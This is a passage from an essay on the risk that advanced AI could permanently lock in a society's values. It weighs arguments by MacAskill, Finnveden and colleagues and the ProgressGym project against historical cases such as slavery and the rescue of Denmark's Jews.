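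Lock-in might not require world domination either. MacAskill points out that a single country could fix its own values, and that several countries could sign treaties that AI systems enforced on all of them. A cruel order that lasted for centuries in one country would be a catastrophe for the people there, even if the rest of the world kept changing.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that fixed values might do little harm, because markets and elections can make selfish people serve one another. This works for people who can trade and vote. The cotton market served mill owners and planters well, but the enslaved people who grew the cotton were treated as property. If the fixed values excluded some people from markets and elections, neither would correct the mistake.

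### Fixing humane norms in place

The same technology could protect humane norms. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say an institution might preserve democratic decision-making or a ban on certain weapons, and that some kinds of stability may be crucial for liberal democracy to last. An AI system that reliably enforced a ban on slavery or torture would solve the commitment problem that undermined Bonaparte's promises to Saint-Domingue. Such a system could also have enforced the Fifteenth Amendment during the decades when no president would.

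The danger is that people would also preserve their mistakes. MacAskill compares having an AI system guard a constitution to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American one. Madison owned slaves, and abolition might have taken even longer if his ghost had been in charge. People today presumably also hold mistaken moral views that they can't identify.

In *ProgressGym* (2024), the AI researcher Tianyi Qiu and colleagues worry that AI trained on present-day values will repeat those values to its users and so reinforce them. To address this, they trained language models on texts from the thirteenth through the twenty-first centuries and set three tasks for alignment methods: tracking values as they change, predicting how they will change next, and managing how people and AI influence each other.

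Learning from moral change is sensible, but a trend in values is not necessarily progress. Between 1790 and 1840, white Southerners went from describing slavery as a necessary evil to describing it as a positive good. A system that learned from their writings over that period might have predicted still stronger support for slavery. Someone has to decide which changes were improvements, and that judgement depends on their own values.

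It may be safer to make a few protections permanent and leave the rest open to change. A rule against enslaving people or shutting them out of political life protects critics' ability to object to everything else. But even this short list could contain an error. An AI system that enforced it would also need enough power to overrule governments, which is close to the power that Davidson and colleagues want nobody to have.

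### No one left outside

Lock-in would be especially dangerous because help for persecuted people has so often come from outside, as it did for Germany's Jews and for Black Southerners. A dominant institution would have no foreign armies to fear and no voters beyond its control. People who lost their protections under it would depend on a change of heart among the powerful. That was rarely enough in the historical cases, and the institution might have designed its AI staff never to change their minds.

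If several powers remained, outsiders could still impose trade sanctions, set a better example or take in refugees, as Sweden took in Denmark's Jews. War would be a much worse remedy than it was in 1945 if both sides had nuclear weapons and AI-run armies. MacAskill also considers a world where defence is so much easier than attack that no country can overthrow another. Other countries could not then remove a cruel government by force, but it could not conquer them either.

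Foreign enemies have ended some moral reversals, but they have also caused others, such as the retreats from bans on torture and landmines. A single world power that began with humane values would be free of that pressure and might keep them longer than any country has. If it abandoned them, its victims would have no foreign refuge like the one Danish Jews found in Sweden in 1943.
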